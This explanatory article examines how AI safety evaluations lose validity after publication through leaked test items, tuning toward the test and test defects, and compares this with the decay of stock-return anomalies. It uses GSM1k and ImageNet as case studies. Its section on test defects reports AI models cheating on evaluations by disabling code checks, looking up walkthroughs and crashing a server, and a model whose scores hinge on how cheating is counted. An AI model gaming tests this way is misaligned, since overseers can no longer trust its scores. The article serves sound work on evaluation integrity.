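# How fast AI safety evaluations lose validity after publication

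## What it means for an evaluation to lose validity

An AI evaluation is any procedure that scores an AI system's abilities or behavior. Developers use evaluations to choose between versions of a model and to decide whether one is safe to release. Governments and customers use the same scores to judge products they cannot inspect. Many evaluations become public because other researchers need the test to check or repeat a result. After publication, test questions end up on web pages that developers collect for training, developers learn what earns a high score, and attackers study the defenses that passed the test. The score may then no longer support the conclusion that people draw from it. Economists have measured something similar in the stock market, where patterns in returns shrink after academics publish them. Whether AI evaluations decay in the same way depends first on what counts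 as decay.

### Benchmarks, red-team sets and tests of defenses

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of grade-school math word problems. For example, a shopper might buy three boxes of six pencils and give four away, and the model gets credit only if it answers that 14 remain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses GSM8K to illustrate the parts of a benchmark: the phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Solving these problems has little practical value in itself, so the benchmark is useful only to the extent that scores on it reflect multi-step reasoning.

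A red-team set is a collection of harmful requests or attack prompts for testing whether a system refuses or blocks them. HarmBench, one such set, has 400 items. About half ask directly for something harmful, such as help with a cybercrime, a quarter put the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. A grader then decides whether the model complied. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analyzed HarmBench results for 81 models on the HELM Safety leaderboard, where two language models grade each reply on a five-point scale. The average pass rate was 67% when a reply passed only if both graders gave it a perfect mark.

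Tests of defenses are more complicated. A defense is anything a developer adds to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules. SmoothLLM, for example, makes small random changes to each prompt to try to break attack strings that work only if every character is intact. To test it, a researcher sends such attacks to the model with and without the defense and compares the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behavior. The attacks are static if the researcher fixed them before building or seeing the defense, and adaptive if someone developed them against this particular defense, for example by searching for strings that still work after the random changes.

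An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which it was measured. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) ask for at least six: what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts the attacker gets, how the judge scores a reply, what burden the defense places on ordinary users, and the exact version of the system tested. The number of attempts alone can change the result. If an attack works on 1% of independent attempts, the probability that it works at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

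### Validity, contamination and retained signal

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Stewart and colleagues use a framework from measurement theory to break such conclusions into data, a claim, and a warrant that connects them. In a refusal evaluation, the data are the passes and failures on individual items, and the claim is that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant is the assumption that the passes result from a tendency to refuse. An evaluation loses validity when the warrant weakens, which can happen while scores hold steady or improve.

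In the narrow sense, contamination is the presence of test items, answers or close variants in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. The paper also uses the term for training on the documents from which the items were written, on news of an event that the model is supposed to predict, or on the general pattern of the items, and for finding the answers during the test. Keeping the items private prevents only direct exposure to them. A private medical benchmark written from published case reports can still be contaminated if the model was trained on those reports.

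To see how much a public test has lost, a researcher can write a fresh form: new, unpublished items that match the public ones in content and difficulty. Suppose a model fails 10% of the public items and 20% of the fresh ones. Retained signal is the failure rate on public items divided by the failure rate on the fresh form:

retained signal = 10% / 20% = 0.5

The public test now reveals half of the failures it should. Anyone relying on the public score expects one error in ten and gets one in five. Comparing accuracies, 90% against 80%, makes this loss look smaller. Errors are usually what matters for safety, so it is better to use the ratio of failure rates.

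Real results can come close to this invented example. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran two models on 89 software tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on altered versions from MaxxBench, whose creators had changed the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 16.2% of attempts at the original tasks and 32.0% at the altered ones, a ratio of 0.51. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 24.2% and 37.5%, a ratio of 0.65. Some of the gap may come from the alterations making the tasks harder, so these ratios are best read as low estimates of how much validity the original tasks retain.

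### Four causes of a rising score

Scores on most benchmarks rise over the years, but average scores can't show why. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 72 models from after June 2024 on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The newer models generally scored well above the older ones despite the harder test. The increase could be due to progress or contamination, and only results for individual items could help distinguish the two.

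*Real improvement* raises scores without making an evaluation less valid. A model that reasons better gets more problems right, public or fresh, and its score still means what it did before. This probably accounts for a good deal of the rise in scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed many benchmarks on a common capability scale and compared those that developers had optimized for with those they had not. Models' measured capability was only 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, hardly more than a random split of the benchmarks would produce. Capability on this scale grew by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference amounts to less than three months of progress. However, the comparison would miss any tuning that lifts scores on both groups of benchmarks alike.

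*Leaked items* raise the score by letting the model recall answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested for this by giving four base models (models trained on text but not yet trained as assistants) a test problem and letting them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next problems of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, in order and with the reference solutions, including the original's misspelling of "example". By this method, 96% of HumanEval had leaked into ERNIE and 9% into a comparable DeepSeek model. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. That adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked problems unaided, and only a fresh form of the test would show how many.

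Leaked test items do not always raise a model's scores much. In a controlled test, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small model on clean data mixed with three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when trained on a similar amount of clean data alone. Training on much more clean data raised the average to 61.2%. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, likewise reports that contamination inflated some scores and left others unchanged. On one set of coding problems, the model scored close to zero with or without contamination. Finding test items in the training data therefore proves that the model was exposed to them, but how much validity the evaluation lost has to be measured separately.

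*Tuning toward the test without leakage* is anything a developer does to fit a model to a test short of training on the test's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, about when developers began to report mixing question-and-answer material into early training. For the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on tasks of each kind, the lead shrank to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Memorized items are a poor explanation for the lead, because on two other benchmarks the newer models had no lead until the researchers recast the questions as multiple choice, a format the newer models had apparently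 become better at. The comparison held computing power fixed, so it doesn't rule out real improvement from using more of it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this practice as cheating, and it is hard to see how a developer could avoid it altogether. Even a developer who trains on no test items fits the model to the test a little by scoring fifty versions and releasing the best one. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated querying of the same held-out test among the ways a test's signal reaches a model.

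The boundary with leakage is also blurred. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. Standard filters removed at most 6.5% of the examples the researchers found. When they trained Olmo 3 on such rewordings of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half it had never seen. It did not improve on a related benchmark, but the comparison is weak because the model was guessing almost at random there. If the effect is real, it complicates measurements of retained signal. The tuning would also raise scores on a fresh form in the same style, so the ratio would stay near 1 even as the score became a worse measure of general reasoning.

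*Defects in the test* are gaps between what the author meant to measure and what the scoring rewards. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test transcripts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found models looking up walkthroughs of hacking challenges, disabling the checks that were supposed to catch faulty code, and crashing a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. On one internal test, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs. On two public benchmarks, the figure was 0.3% or less.

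How an evaluation scores cheating can greatly change its result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, but if it counted as success, the horizon was more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

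A gap of this kind may have been in the test since publication, but it does no harm until a model is capable enough to exploit it. The test loses validity at that point, even though nobody has changed it.

Real improvement is the only one of the four causes that leaves an evaluation's validity intact. It can still saturate a benchmark, meaning the benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart, even though their scores may be accurate.

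### Tests that were weak from the start

Some evaluations never supported the conclusion drawn from them, which is different from losing validity over time. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse lies behind all the items in HarmBench. If it does, one number per model, together with item properties such as difficulty, should predict fairly well which items that model passes. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. Their best version with one number per model had a prediction error of 0.322 (on a logarithmic measure where lower is better). Giving each model three numbers, one each for outright requests, long scenarios and copyright, cut the error to 0.258. A model's HarmBench score is therefore a blend, and two models with equal scores may differ a good deal in how they handle a plain request for something dangerous. The finding holds for the 81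 models in the sample, but HarmBench had this mixture of items from the beginning, so the finding can be explained without any change over time.

Many benchmarks are published without evidence that they are valid. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark articles. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was intended to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examined 56 benchmarks, found cases where scores correlated more strongly between benchmarks that shared a format than between benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

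Retained signal measures what a test has lost since publication, not whether the test was good to begin with. If a fresh form copies a poor design, it has the same faults, so the two failure rates agree and their ratio is 1.

### The direction of the error

Leakage makes a model look better at whatever the test rewards. Whether that is dangerous depends on the test. A refusal test rewards refusals, so a model trained on the test's requests will decline them but may still comply with new ones. The model looks safer than it is, and a developer may release it on that evidence.

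*FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability tests, defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an adversary along a path to misuse, whether or not any harm follows. If the answers to a test's questions on virology or hacking have leaked, the model looks more capable than it is, and so more dangerous. Cheating has the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked on its hacking tasks tried to cheat some of the time, and that staff read through transcripts before publication to keep this from inflating the results.

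Overestimating a model's danger is safer than underestimating it, but it still causes problems. A developer may hold back a harmless model, and after a few false alarms people may dismiss a real one as contamination. Leaked answers can also raise a score above the model's true ability, so the score is not reliable as either a lower or an upper bound. This undermines a common precaution, recommended in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), of treating capability results as lower bounds because better prompting or tools might reveal abilities that the testers missed.

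### What to ask of each case

To say that an evaluation has decayed, one must know how much validity it lost, over what time, and compared with what baseline. The baseline is the easiest to get wrong. If the fresh form in the earlier example was slightly too hard, a model whose training cutoff (the date its training data ends) fell before the test came out might fail 12% of the public items and 15% of the fresh ones. Its ratio of 0.8 cannot be due to leakage. The newer model's 0.5 should then be compared with 0.8, which leaves 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63%, of the original signal. Without the older model's result, the 20% gap caused by the harder fresh form would be mistaken for lost validity.

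The speed of the loss matters because an evaluation that loses half its signal in six months calls for a different response from one that takes six years. The natural summary is a half-life, the time in which retained signal falls by half if it decays at a constant proportional rate. Published estimates are scarce. Ulurmak and Kurban declined to give one even for the simpler question of how soon benchmarks need replacing, saying this would require a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated score histories, and uncertainty estimates.

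## Stock-market anomalies after publication

Finance has a much longer record than AI safety evaluation of what happens to a finding after publication. Researchers have published more than 200 methods for predicting which stocks will do better than others. The market produces new returns every month, so anyone can check whether a published method still works.

### How a return predictor makes money

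A return predictor is a characteristic of a company that investors can observe in advance and that has been correlated with the later returns on its stock. A well-known example is momentum, where stocks that rose over the past several months have tended to keep outperforming stocks that fell. Other predictors include a company's accounting value relative to its market price and how fast its assets have grown. Economists call the link between a predictor and returns an anomaly if standard pricing theories don't explain it.

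To measure the return from trading on a predictor, a researcher ranks stocks by it each month, buys the fifth with the highest predicted returns, and sells short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later, which makes money if the price falls. If the top fifth rises by 1.5% in a month and the bottom fifth by 0.9%, this long-short portfolio earns 1.5% − 0.9% = 0.6%. If the whole market had done five percentage points worse, both groups would have done worse by about that much, and the portfolio would still have earned roughly 0.6%.

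There are several possible reasons for such a return, and they differ on whether it should last. The pattern may be a fluke, found because researchers tried many variables, in which case it should vanish in new data. It may compensate investors for bearing a risk, and then it should last however many people know about it. Or investors may have mispriced the stocks. In that case, traders who read the research should buy the underpriced ones and sell the overpriced ones until the remaining gain is too small to be worth pursuing.

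### Three windows

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, told these explanations apart by using the gap, usually several years, between the end of a study's data and its publication in a journal. A fluke should already have vanished during that gap, but most traders have not yet heard of the pattern. They tracked 97 predictors from 80 studies through the original sample, the gap, and the period after publication, up to 2013.

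| Period | Average length | Average return per month | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| Gap before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The drops come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier performance:

monthly return = predictor's baseline + β₁ (if in the gap) + β₂ (if after publication) + noise

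The estimates were −0.150 percentage points for β₁ and −0.337 for β₂, which are drops of 26% and 58% from the original 0.582. The raw averages in the table imply drops of 31% and 55%, largely because they weight every predictor equally, while the regression weights every month equally. The standard errors are large, with a 95% range of roughly 0% to 52% for the drop in the gap and 28% to 88% for the drop after publication. Still, the difference between the two drops is statistically significant, and so is the return that remains.

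McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper bound on the effect of data mining, which here means searching through many variables and reporting the ones that happened to work. A fluke should disappear as soon as the original sample ends, so the gap should already include the full effect of data mining. But some traders read drafts that researchers circulate before publication, and their trading also lowers returns in the gap, so data mining probably accounts for less than 26%. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 points (58 − 26) to traders who learned of the predictor from the publication. They regard the 32 points as a minimum because the 26% may include some informed trading.

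Take a predictor that earned 5% a year in its original sample. If its return fell by the average amounts, it would earn 5% × 0.74 = 3.7% between the end of the sample and publication, and 5% × 0.42 = 2.1% after publication. Of the 2.9 percentage points lost, at most 1.3 were a statistical fluke, and informed trading removed at least 1.6. If the full 1.3 points were a fluke, the real return was originally 3.7%, and trading removed 1.6 / 3.7, or 43%, of it. If none of it was a fluke, trading removed 58% of the original 5%. An AI evaluation needs the same baseline correction when its fresh form was slightly too hard from the start.

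The estimates changed considerably before they reached print. In a May 2013 draft, McLean and Pontiff had 82 predictors and based their main tests on the 72 they could reproduce. Returns fell by 10% in the gap between the original sample and publication, which was not distinguishable from zero, and by 35% after publication. In their example, a 5% return fell to 4.5% and then to 3.25%, compared with 3.7% and 2.1% using the final figures. Leaving out weak predictors does not explain the change, because the final paper's results for 85 stronger predictors work out to drops of 28% and 59%. The part of the decline that McLean and Pontiff attributed to publication changed less, rising from 25 percentage points to 32.

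### Which predictors faded most

Returns fell the most for predictors with the highest original returns. A predictor whose original monthly return was one standard deviation (0.395 points) above average lost about 0.22 points a month more after publication than the average predictor. This fits the idea that traders go after the most profitable patterns first. It also fits data mining, since the highest returns are the most likely to be partly due to luck.

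Risk is a poor explanation for most of the decline. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) read the original papers behind 199 predictors and found that only 18% attributed the return to risk. Returns on those predictors fell by 71% after the original sample, compared with 42% for the rest, even though returns that compensate for risk should have held up best. The difference is only marginally significant.

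If mispricing causes these returns, they should fall less after publication in small, thinly traded or volatile stocks, which are expensive or risky to trade. McLean and Pontiff found that predictors concentrated in such stocks do earn more after publication, but they also earned more before it. The evidence that their returns fell less is weak. Of six measures of trading cost, only the dollar volume of trading had a statistically significant link to the size of the decline. In their 2013 draft, McLean and Pontiff had reported larger declines where stocks had little idiosyncratic risk (price swings that market and industry movements don't explain), but in the final paper this link is close to zero.

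Trading records are more direct evidence that people acted on the research. After publication, trading volume in the stocks that a predictor selects rose by about 19% beyond the general growth in trading. Short selling also shifted toward predicted losers. In the original samples, the share of stock sold short was 0.143 percentage points higher for predicted losers than for predicted winners. After publication, the difference was 0.315 points larger.

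### Publication or the passage of time

Half of the 97 predictors had been published by 2001, when US stock markets began quoting prices in decimals. Trading became much cheaper around then, and computerized trading spread, so for a typical predictor the years after publication were also years of cheap trading. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, report that the median of about 200 published predictors earned 0.48% a month through 2005 and 0.19% afterwards. Among roughly the 3,000 largest stocks, the median fell from 0.26% to 0.07%, which even small trading costs would wipe out. Chen and Welch attribute the decline to both publication and better trading technology, but don't separate their effects.

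McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average of all predictors in the same month to remove anything that affected the whole group at once. The drop after publication was still 53%.

Chen and colleagues used a different method and found less evidence that publication causes the decline. They built 29,000 ratios from company accounts without relying on any theory. For each published predictor, they selected the ratios that would have looked statistically significant over that predictor's original sample, about 6,000 on average. After the sample ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their return and the mechanically chosen ratios kept 51%. If publication were the main cause of the decline, the ratios that nobody had singled out should have held up better.

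This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because many of the ratios picked up the same themes as the published research, such as heavy investment or new share issues. Traders acting on a published predictor would also have reduced the returns on similar unpublished ones. Another result from Chen and colleagues is harder to dismiss. When they allowed for a general fall in returns after 2004, predictors without a risk explanation no longer showed a drop after the original sample, while the post-2004 fall alone removed about 60% of the original return. A single break in 2004 is a cruder control than McLean and Pontiff's monthly comparison, and it may absorb some of the effect of papers published around that time. Even so, the size of the publication effect evidently depends on how one adjusts for changes in returns over time.

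Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere could read the same journals, so publication is not enough by itself to produce the decline. They conclude that barriers to trading can keep markets separate, and that the anomalies tend to be mispricing rather than flukes. The result is consistent with publication causing the US decline if traders need both the information and a cheap way to act on it. It is also consistent with cheaper trading in the US causing most of the decline.

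Performance can drop after a release date because of how the date was chosen. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, examined 1,726 rule-based strategies that ten financial institutions sold to large investors. Before launch, a strategy's record is a backtest, which calculates what its rules would have earned on past data. Adjusted to the same level of risk, the strategies returned 4.1% in the last year of the backtest and 1.0% in the first year of real trading. Much of the gap was due to timing. Strategies launched after an unusually good spell for their category went on to lose over four percentage points more than those launched after a poor one. Lucky timing probably explains little of the decline in McLean and Pontiff's data. They found that the last 12 months of the original samples were better than average, which may be because academics stopped collecting data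 after a good run, but the next 12 months were about as good as the original sample as a whole.

### How much was never there

Some researchers think many of the anomalies were never real. Hou, Xue and Zhang recalculated 452 anomalies and reported in 2020 that 65% did not reach ordinary statistical significance. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, object that only about 26% of those anomalies had clearly been significant in the original papers, so many of the insignificant results agree with the original ones. When they recalculated about 200 predictors themselves, they reproduced nearly all the original findings.

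Chen and Zimmermann also estimate how much of a typical published return is luck. They work with the t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error. Each t-statistic is a true value plus noise, and the noise has a variance of 1. If predictors had no real differences in return, their t-statistics would therefore also have a variance of about 1, and any additional spread must be real:

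share due to luck = 1 / variance of the t-statistics

The variance has to cover everything researchers tried, published or not, so Chen and Zimmermann infer it from the distribution of published results. They estimate it at about 10, which makes the luck share 10%. More elaborate models by several teams give 10% to 15%. These figures are all well below McLean and Pontiff's upper bound of 26%.

The same formula gives nearly the opposite answer for recent returns. Chen and Welch applied it to large stocks after 2005 and found a variance of 1.09, which means luck accounts for about 92% of the spread. The best predictor in that period earned 0.66% a month, but only 0.06% after the correction. Together, the two calculations suggest that most predictors were real when researchers found them and have since become almost worthless in large stocks.

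Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, put more weight on overfitting, which means fitting a strategy too closely to quirks of past data. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and measured each one's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility). For strategies that worked in the original data, the ratio fell by 43% on average after publication. The year of publication explained about 30% of the variation in decay between strategies, with newer ones decaying more. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or a result that depended on a few stocks, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy explained almost no additional variation.

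Those percentages concern why some strategies decayed more than others. They don't show how much of the average decline was due to overfitting, and that share could be small. The effect of publication year could also reflect either overfitting or trading, because researchers may have searched harder for patterns in later years and traders may have exploited them faster. Falck and colleagues also found that performance began to fall about 18 months before publication, when preprints were probably circulating. They suspect that the fall was too fast for traders to have caused it.

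### Why an average drop is not a half-life

A drop of 58% sounds like slightly more than one half-life. But it is an average over the whole period after publication, which lasted 13 years for the average predictor, and very different histories can produce the same average. If a return fades toward zero with half-life *H*, its average over *T* years is

average = starting return × (1 − 2<sup>−T/H</sup>) / (0.693 × T/H)

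Suppose the 5% predictor averages 2.1% over the 13 years after publication. It may have started that period at the full 5% and faded with a half-life of about 4.3 years, or fallen to 3.7% before publication and then faded with a half-life of about 7.1 years. It may also have dropped to 2.1% on the day of publication and stayed there, in which case no half-life describes the decline.

Shorter windows help, but they are noisy. In the first two years after publication, McLean and Pontiff found returns a little over 0.20 percentage points a month below the original level. The monthly shortfall was 0.41 points in the third year, 0.43 in the fourth, 0.21 in the fifth, and 0.34 after that. McLean and Pontiff knew of no theory about how long the decay should take or what shape it should have.

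Using an average over the previous three years, Chen and Zimmermann found that anomaly returns were down about 25% three years after the original sample ended, 40% after five years, and 50% after ten. The half-life was about 6 years between years three and five, but about 19 years between years five and ten. A single half-life fitted to the whole decade would predict too little loss early on and too much later. The slowdown makes sense if traders lose interest once the remaining return barely covers their costs.

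The decay itself can also distort the measurement. Pénasse (2022) points out in *Understanding Alpha Decay* that a portfolio built on an anomaly makes a one-time gain while the market corrects the mispricing. When traders discover an underpriced stock and bid it up, existing holders profit, even though future returns will be lower. An analyst who looks only at past returns may mistake this gain for evidence that the anomaly is still strong.

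### How far the comparison with AI tests goes

Traders can act on a published predictor much as developers and attackers can act on a public test. Some of the later decline in either field may also have nothing to do with publication. If a benchmark's author keeps only the questions that current models get wrong, the models will have missed some of them by bad luck. Scores will then rise on the next run without any leakage, much as a lucky predictor does worse in new data. The three-window design can help separate this effect from later losses in AI tests too, by comparing models with training cutoffs before and after publication.

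However, AI tests have no equivalent of a market price. Trading on a predictor reduces its return, and traders stop when it is no longer profitable, which tends to leave some of the return in place. When one developer's model memorizes a benchmark, other developers' models can still memorize it, and a high score is still an advantage. There is no obvious reason for the decay to level off before the test is useless. The damage can also differ between models, as the uneven leakage of HumanEval showed, whereas a fall in a predictor's return affects everyone who trades on it.

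Models also improve, which makes it harder to see when a safety test is losing validity. A predictor whose return falls from 5% to 2.1% has become less valuable to investors, whatever the reason, but a similar fall in the failure rate on a safety test may mean that models have become safer. Researchers can test an old predictor on each new month of market data, whereas a fresh test of a benchmark requires someone to write a new version.

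## GSM8K and its newly written twin

In 2024 the data company Scale AI hired people to write new problems in the style of GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By then the top models were getting over 95% of GSM8K right. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used the new set, GSM1k, to test whether models did as well on problems they could not have seen.

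### Writing a matched test

Human annotators wrote every GSM1k problem without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that took that many. Other annotators then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem on which the solver's answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a further audit. The answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than in GSM8K, and models make more mistakes with large numbers. A final cut to 1,205 problems brought the answers closer in size to GSM8K's.

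Zhang and colleagues checked the match in several ways. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, and rewarded them for picking the odd one out. People succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, which is consistent with the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. The new problems may therefore have been slightly easier, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference of 10% in either direction.

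GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained on data from before GSM8K came out, scored about the same on both tests. However, both models were so bad at arithmetic that a modest difference in difficulty between the tests would hardly have affected their scores.

### Which models lost points

The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that gets 80% right, sampling error alone can produce a gap of about 3 points, so one model's result means little by itself. But almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The scores of the frontier models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, dropped little or not at all.

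The frontier models' results have two obvious explanations. Their developers may have been more careful to keep test problems out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that memorized answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model. Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of GSM1k, about as much as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

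Gaps measured in points can hide a large loss of validity in strong models. A model that falls from 60% to 54% has a retained signal of 40/46, or 0.87. A model that falls from 95% to 92% loses half as many points, but its retained signal is lower, at 5/8, or 0.63. GSM1k is too small to measure retained signal well for strong models. If a model fails 5% of both tests, its retained signal is 1, but the 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.4.

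As Angulo and colleagues note, models that do very well on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names or numbers, or adds an irrelevant clause. GSM1k can't reveal this weakness because it copies GSM8K's style.

### How much was memorization

To test whether memorization explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. For a problem with *c* characters, the measure is

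log-likelihood per character = (1/*c*) × sum of log *p*(next token, given the text so far)

where a token is a word or part of a word. Models with larger gaps tended to have higher likelihoods, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). (The abstract gives 0.36 as a squared correlation, which would be a stronger link, but the analysis itself gives it as the correlation.) Each extra point of gap went with an increase of about 0.012 per character, which makes a 250-character problem about 20 times as probable.

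The exceptions suggest that leakage was only part of the cause. The Llemma models had high likelihoods and a few GSM8K problems in their public training data, but almost no gap. Math-Shepherd, a math model built on Mistral, had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned GSM8K's solution methods indirectly, from a second model that graded its reasoning during training. Ordinary tuning toward GSM8K may also have contributed.

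*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that GSM1k could also be harder than GSM8K in some way that nobody thought to match. Researchers could not tell from a gap in scores alone whether this was the cause.

By late 2026, GSM8K had leaked much more thoroughly into at least one model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems along with their answers, compared with 0.8% to 5.1% for three other base models. ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K, or 17.2% with every leaked problem marked wrong, so it solved about 92% of the problems it could reproduce and 86% of the rest. It probably would have done fairly well without the leak, but it may also have trained on some of the problems it didn't reproduce, in which case 86% is too high an estimate.

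GSM1k is now public too. Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish it by June 2025, and the problems are on the data-sharing site Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. Anyone repeating the comparison with a new model would need a third set of problems.

### How a score can fall without leakage

Zhang and colleagues took the idea for GSM1k from a study of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years. They took new images from the same sources and followed the original labeling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

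Such a drop has three possible parts:

drop = overfitting to the old images + greater difficulty of the new images + sampling error

Sampling error is only about 1 point with 10,000 new ImageNet images. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, the newer models should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the newer models tended to lose slightly less. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, the relationship was roughly

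new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

so each point gained on the old test was worth more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop came from slightly harder images.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains how harder images could get into the new dataset despite careful matching. Recht and colleagues had matched the images on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that an image fit its label. They estimated this share from about ten workers per image, so chance could greatly affect the estimates.

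Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. Suppose someone has trick coins that always land heads and wants to find more like them. They flip many ordinary coins ten times each and keep the few that land heads every time. The records match, but the new coins will land heads only half the time in later flips. In the same way, some of the new images were included because of lucky ratings and were harder than they seemed. When Engstrom and colleagues collected ratings from 40 new workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for the bias shrank the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

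The same thing could happen with GSM1k, because the number of steps is only a rough measure of a problem's difficulty. If the annotators' problems were generally harder than GSM8K's, matching on steps would leave some of that difference. The timed test with 14 people showed no sign of this, but it was too imprecise to rule it out.

The ImageNet results also show a problem with using an older model as a baseline. AlexNet's ratio of failure rates on the old and new tests was 43.5/56.0, or 0.78, and the best model's was 17.1/27.8, or 0.62. Most of this drop had nothing to do with overfitting. A strong model makes few errors on easy images, so a few extra hard ones raise its failure rate by a larger proportion. Dividing 0.62 by 0.78 would therefore overstate how much signal the old test had lost for the best model, putting the loss at about a fifth. A baseline model should be about as capable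 as the model under test, as well as free of leakage. Such models are hard to find, since models with earlier training cutoffs are usually weaker.

### Reuse when the answers stay secret

The competition website Kaggle offers a cleaner test of whether repeated use makes a benchmark less valid. Contestants submit predictions for a whole test set, which Kaggle has randomly split into two parts. During the contest they see only their score on one part, and their score on the other decides the winner. Because the split is random, neither part should be systematically harder, so contestants who tuned their models to the visible score should do better on that part than on the other.

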